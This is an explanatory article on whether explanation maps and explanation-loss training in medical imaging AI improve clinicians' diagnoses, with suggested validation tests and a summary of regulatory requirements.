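The most favourable recent result comes from *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Radiologists and less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

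*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main figures. The trial included 50 radiologists and 75 other participants, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. A clinician who would be right 80% of the time without AI would be right 88% of the time with such advice.

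This figure combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the annotations, and it leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. Clinicians who saw the annotations were less likely to reject correct advice, which is better evidence for the annotations. Gaube and colleagues also found that the annotations improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed, but did not save time.

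Ignoring correct advice caused more errors in this trial than following wrong advice, partly because correct advice was four times as common. Suppose someone read 50 scans, 40 with correct advice and 10 with wrong advice. If they wrongly ignored 10% of the correct advice and followed 30% of the wrong advice, they would make four errors from ignoring advice and three from following it. With a less accurate AI, following wrong advice could easily cause more errors than ignoring correct advice.

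Results from other studies of doctors differ on how much explanations add to a prediction. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy images, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without them. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that false alarms fell from about 32% of healthy images to 23%.

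*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a less encouraging study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Only eight of the review's studies (15.7%) were rated at low risk of bias.

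### Doctors and a model trained with an explanation loss

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) presented the melanoma model in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The model detects features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns and black dots near the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features typical of the disease. Fourteen dermatologists had marked such features on 3,611 images. The explanation loss is a Dice loss between the Grad-CAM map for each feature and the region the dermatologists marked. It has a weight of 10, compared with 1 for the classification loss.

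If a feature is absent, the target for its map is a blank mask. Under the formula as printed in the paper, any heat map has a Dice overlap of zero with a blank mask, so the loss is the same wherever the heat falls. The loss therefore trains the model where to put heat for features that are present, but not for absent ones. A doctor would see the map for an absent feature when the model wrongly reports that feature.

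The model's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for a network trained without the annotations. Its maps overlapped more with the regions that clinicians marked (0.48 against 0.39), and the average heat inside the lesion was 35.9 times the heat outside, compared with 4.1 times for the other network. Chanda and colleagues take this as reassurance that the model does not rely on rulers and pen marks on the skin. But well-placed Grad-CAM maps are weaker evidence of this when the model was trained to produce them.

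The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images in three phases. The clinicians worked alone in the first phase, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and also saw an explanation in the third. The explanation combined outlined regions, text and the model's confidence. The figures are percentages.

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
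| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0 | 67.9 |

The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, which was not significant. The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not significant either, but its confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so substantial harm remains possible. Trust was almost the same whether the model's confidence was high or low, even though the third phase displayed that confidence on screen.

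These results do not show what the explanation loss contributed. Clinicians never saw maps from the network trained without the annotations, so the study only compared their performance with and without one model's explanations. The phases also came in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with eye tracking, reported that explanations did improve accuracy.

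### Validation or explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that clinicians should not rely on explanations at all. As Chanda and colleagues summarise the argument, thorough testing on internal and external data can address doubts about a model's reliability without the problems that explanations introduce.

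The main problem is that a map shows which part of an image the model used, but not what it detected there. If heat covers the lower left of a mole, the model might have used an irregular border, a hair or a pen mark in that area. A dermatologist who sees an irregular border there will naturally assume that the model used it. This makes the dermatologist more confident in the diagnosis, even though the dermatologist, not the map, supplied the reason for it.

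One argument for explanation maps is that validation describes average performance, while a clinician has to decide about one patient. If a model is right 90% of the time, the clinician still can't tell from that figure which patients it gets wrong, but a map might show this. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied software for judging how far cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists catch errors by checking individual lesions, but it did not let them check how the software used those lesions to classify the cancer.

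An explanation map can help a radiologist check a model's finding by showing where to look, even if it doesn't faithfully show what the model used. If the map highlights the base of the left lung and the radiologist finds nothing there, the radiologist may correctly reject a false alarm. The map helps much less when the model misses a disease, because there may be no reported finding to check.

Explanation maps can help clinicians catch a model's errors only if the maps look different when the model is wrong and clinicians notice the difference. The evidence for both is weak. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the maps did little to separate false alarms from correct flags. In the Michigan experiment, the maps did look different, but most of the harm remained. Kayser and colleagues found at most a small benefit from maps alone, and only when the quality of the map matched the quality of the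 advice.

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore seem right that a hospital should use validation to decide whether to adopt a model, since explanation maps can't answer that question. The hospital could still add maps to the display afterwards if a reader study shows that they help clinicians catch errors.

### Testing what the explanation loss contributed

A developer who advertises a map-trained model should be able to show that training the maps improved it. The most useful evidence is a comparison with a model trained without the explanation loss but with the same network, training images and amount of tuning. Both models should be tested at a hospital that supplied no training data, on every eligible patient over some period, so that nobody can choose the images.

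The developer should report AUC along with the shares of diseased patients caught and healthy patients flagged at the alarm threshold the product will use. AUC alone is not enough, since Chapagai and colleagues' model missed almost every patient with fluid in the lungs at Stanford despite a reasonable AUC. The number of diseased patients tested also matters, because a model that catches 80 of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

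This test shows whether the explanation loss helped at that hospital, but not why, and it won't expose a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. A good result at one outside hospital may not hold at the next, particularly if its scanners or patients are very different.

Training a control model on wrong annotations shows whether a gain depends on the doctors' knowledge of where to look. In visual question answering, the gains from two methods did not depend on correct annotations. A gain like that may still be real, but the hospital should not pay extra for expert annotations to get it. The control shows little about what the model relies on.

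Repeated training runs show whether the difference is larger than chance variation between runs. Suppose the F1 score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the developer trains each version five times. The standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.02 × √(2/5), or about 0.013, so a gain of 0.02 could easily be chance. Repeated runs don't reveal a flaw that every run shares. They also test the training method rather than one particular model, so the model the hospital receives still needs its own tests.

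### Testing what the model relies on

Suppose two models have the same AUC and, on average, 60% of the heat in each model's maps falls inside the lesion box. A buyer who looks only at these two measures has no reason to prefer either model. The developer then takes 100 X-rays in which both models correctly report the disease and replaces the lesion with realistic healthy tissue. Model A still reports the disease in 8 of the edited images, and model B in 70.

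The difference is far too large to be due to chance, with 95% intervals of roughly 4 to 15 for model A and 60 to 78 for model B. Most of model B's positive calls evidently don't depend on the lesion, even though its maps are as well placed as model A's.

The developer also has to rule out damage from the editing itself by painting over an area of the same size elsewhere in the lungs. Nearly all of model A's calls should stay the same after that edit. The report should give the scores as well as the counts, because a score that drops from 0.95 to 0.55 still counts as a positive call at a threshold of 0.5, even though the lesion clearly affected it.

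A prediction that stays the same after the removal can still rest on real evidence of disease. For example, a collapsed lung can push the heart to one side, and the model may be using that shift. A doctor should therefore check some of the 70 images for other signs of disease that the edit left behind.

The low count also doesn't show that model A ignores the background, because the model might report disease only when an image has both the lesion and a familiar background. To check, the developer keeps the lesion and replaces the background with one from a healthy patient at another hospital. The table uses invented counts out of 100 to show how to interpret the two tests together.

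| Calls that survive lesion removal | Calls that survive a background swap | Likely explanation | Mistakes to expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | The model relies mainly on the lesion | Misses when lesions look unfamiliar |
| 8 | 15 | The model needs both | Misses when the background is unfamiliar |
| 70 | 90 | Either is enough | False alarms when the background resembles that of diseased patients |
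| 70 | 15 | The model relies mainly on the background | Misses and false alarms |

A background swap exposed the cat-and-dog model whose heat fell mostly on the animal. Swaps are harder to do well in X-rays, because lesions blend into the surrounding tissue and a pasted one can leave a visible edge. Swapping backgrounds between patients with the same diagnosis helps check the effect of the editing. Background swaps also can't isolate a shortcut such as sharpness. To test for that, the developer would have to change the sharpness of the whole image and count how many diagnoses change.

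The developer should also compute a type of map that was not used in training. If training used Grad-CAM, a map made by covering patches of the image is a better choice than a close relative of Grad-CAM, which would draw on the same late-layer features. Better alignment on the second map would suggest that training changed more than the appearance of the first, but it would not show that the diagnosis depends on the lesion.

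These three tests don't require retraining the model. A hospital with access to the model, a hundred suitable images and someone who can edit them could run the first test itself.

### Testing with patient groups and clinicians

A model can do well on average but badly for some groups of patients. To show which patients are at risk from its mistakes, developers should report results by age, sex and, for skin images, skin tone. They should also report results separately for portable and standard X-rays, and for patients who already have a chest tube and those who don't, because models are known to use these differences as shortcuts. Developers can't break down results by a characteristic that nobody recorded, and estimates for small groups are imprecise. In a group with 20 cancers, one more miss lowers the detection rate by 5 percentage points.

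The maps need the same breakdown. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined software that assesses surgeons' skill and explains its assessments. For needle handling, the researchers compared surgeons operating on prostates of different sizes. The explanations were more reliable for one group at one hospital (0.54 versus 0.47), equally reliable for both at a second, and more reliable for the other group at a third (0.63 versus 0.58). A check at only the developer's own hospital would have given the wrong impression of the other two.

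The last test is a reader study with the clinicians who will use the product. To isolate the explanation loss, it needs four conditions:

- no AI
- the prediction alone
- the prediction with a map from the model trained without the loss
- the prediction with a map from the model trained with it

The predictions should be the same in the last three conditions, so the researchers should choose cases on which the two models agree. Some of those predictions must be wrong, and the maps for them must be the ones the models actually produce, because boxes that experts draw for the study can't show whether a product's own maps would expose its errors.

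Studies should report results for right and wrong advice separately. The hospital can then combine them using its own estimate of how often the model will be right, as in the calculation for Xu and colleagues' skin images. Studies should also include many cases where the advice is wrong. With only two per person, as in the skin study and the experiment with boxes, the results depend a lot on chance.

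In a study, clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that researchers can tell a change of mind from a mistake the clinician would have made anyway. Zewe reports that this order may also be safer in practice. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's diagnosis first tended to make clinicians defer to it more, although it made no difference to final accuracy.

Trust and satisfaction are not substitutes for accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reports that in four of seven imaging studies, explanations raised clinicians' trust. More trust helps only if clinicians follow right advice more often without following wrong advice just as often. The average may also hide important differences between people, a point Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues emphasise in *The human factor in explainable artificial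 intelligence*, their work on estimating the age of a pregnancy from images.

Even a good reader study cannot reproduce a busy clinic. Participants know they are being tested, and they see errors more often than they would with a very accurate product. After months of mostly correct advice, a clinician may stop checking the maps. Only monitoring after the product is in use can detect this change.

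### What the rules require

Regulators mostly ask for information that clinicians can use, which need not be a heat map. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan article. US law also exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a map to an X-ray model does not exempt it.

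The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act does not prescribe explanation maps, and a map that increases agreement with wrong advice would fit poorly with Article 14.

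Chanda and colleagues write that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by their users. This claim is broader than the law's wording. The law's main provisions on automated decisions give rights to the people affected by them. They concern decisions made solely by automated means, which differ from those of a doctor who uses a model's output as one piece of evidence.

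Two checklists cover what researchers should report. Under TRIPOD+AI, which is for clinical prediction models, they should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key patient groups. Under CLAIM, which is for AI in medical imaging, they should describe any explanation method and how they validated it, and report testing on external data. Because these are reporting standards, researchers can follow them and still have weak results. Neither checklist specifically includes lesion removal or a control with wrong annotations, so hospitals that want those results will have to request them.
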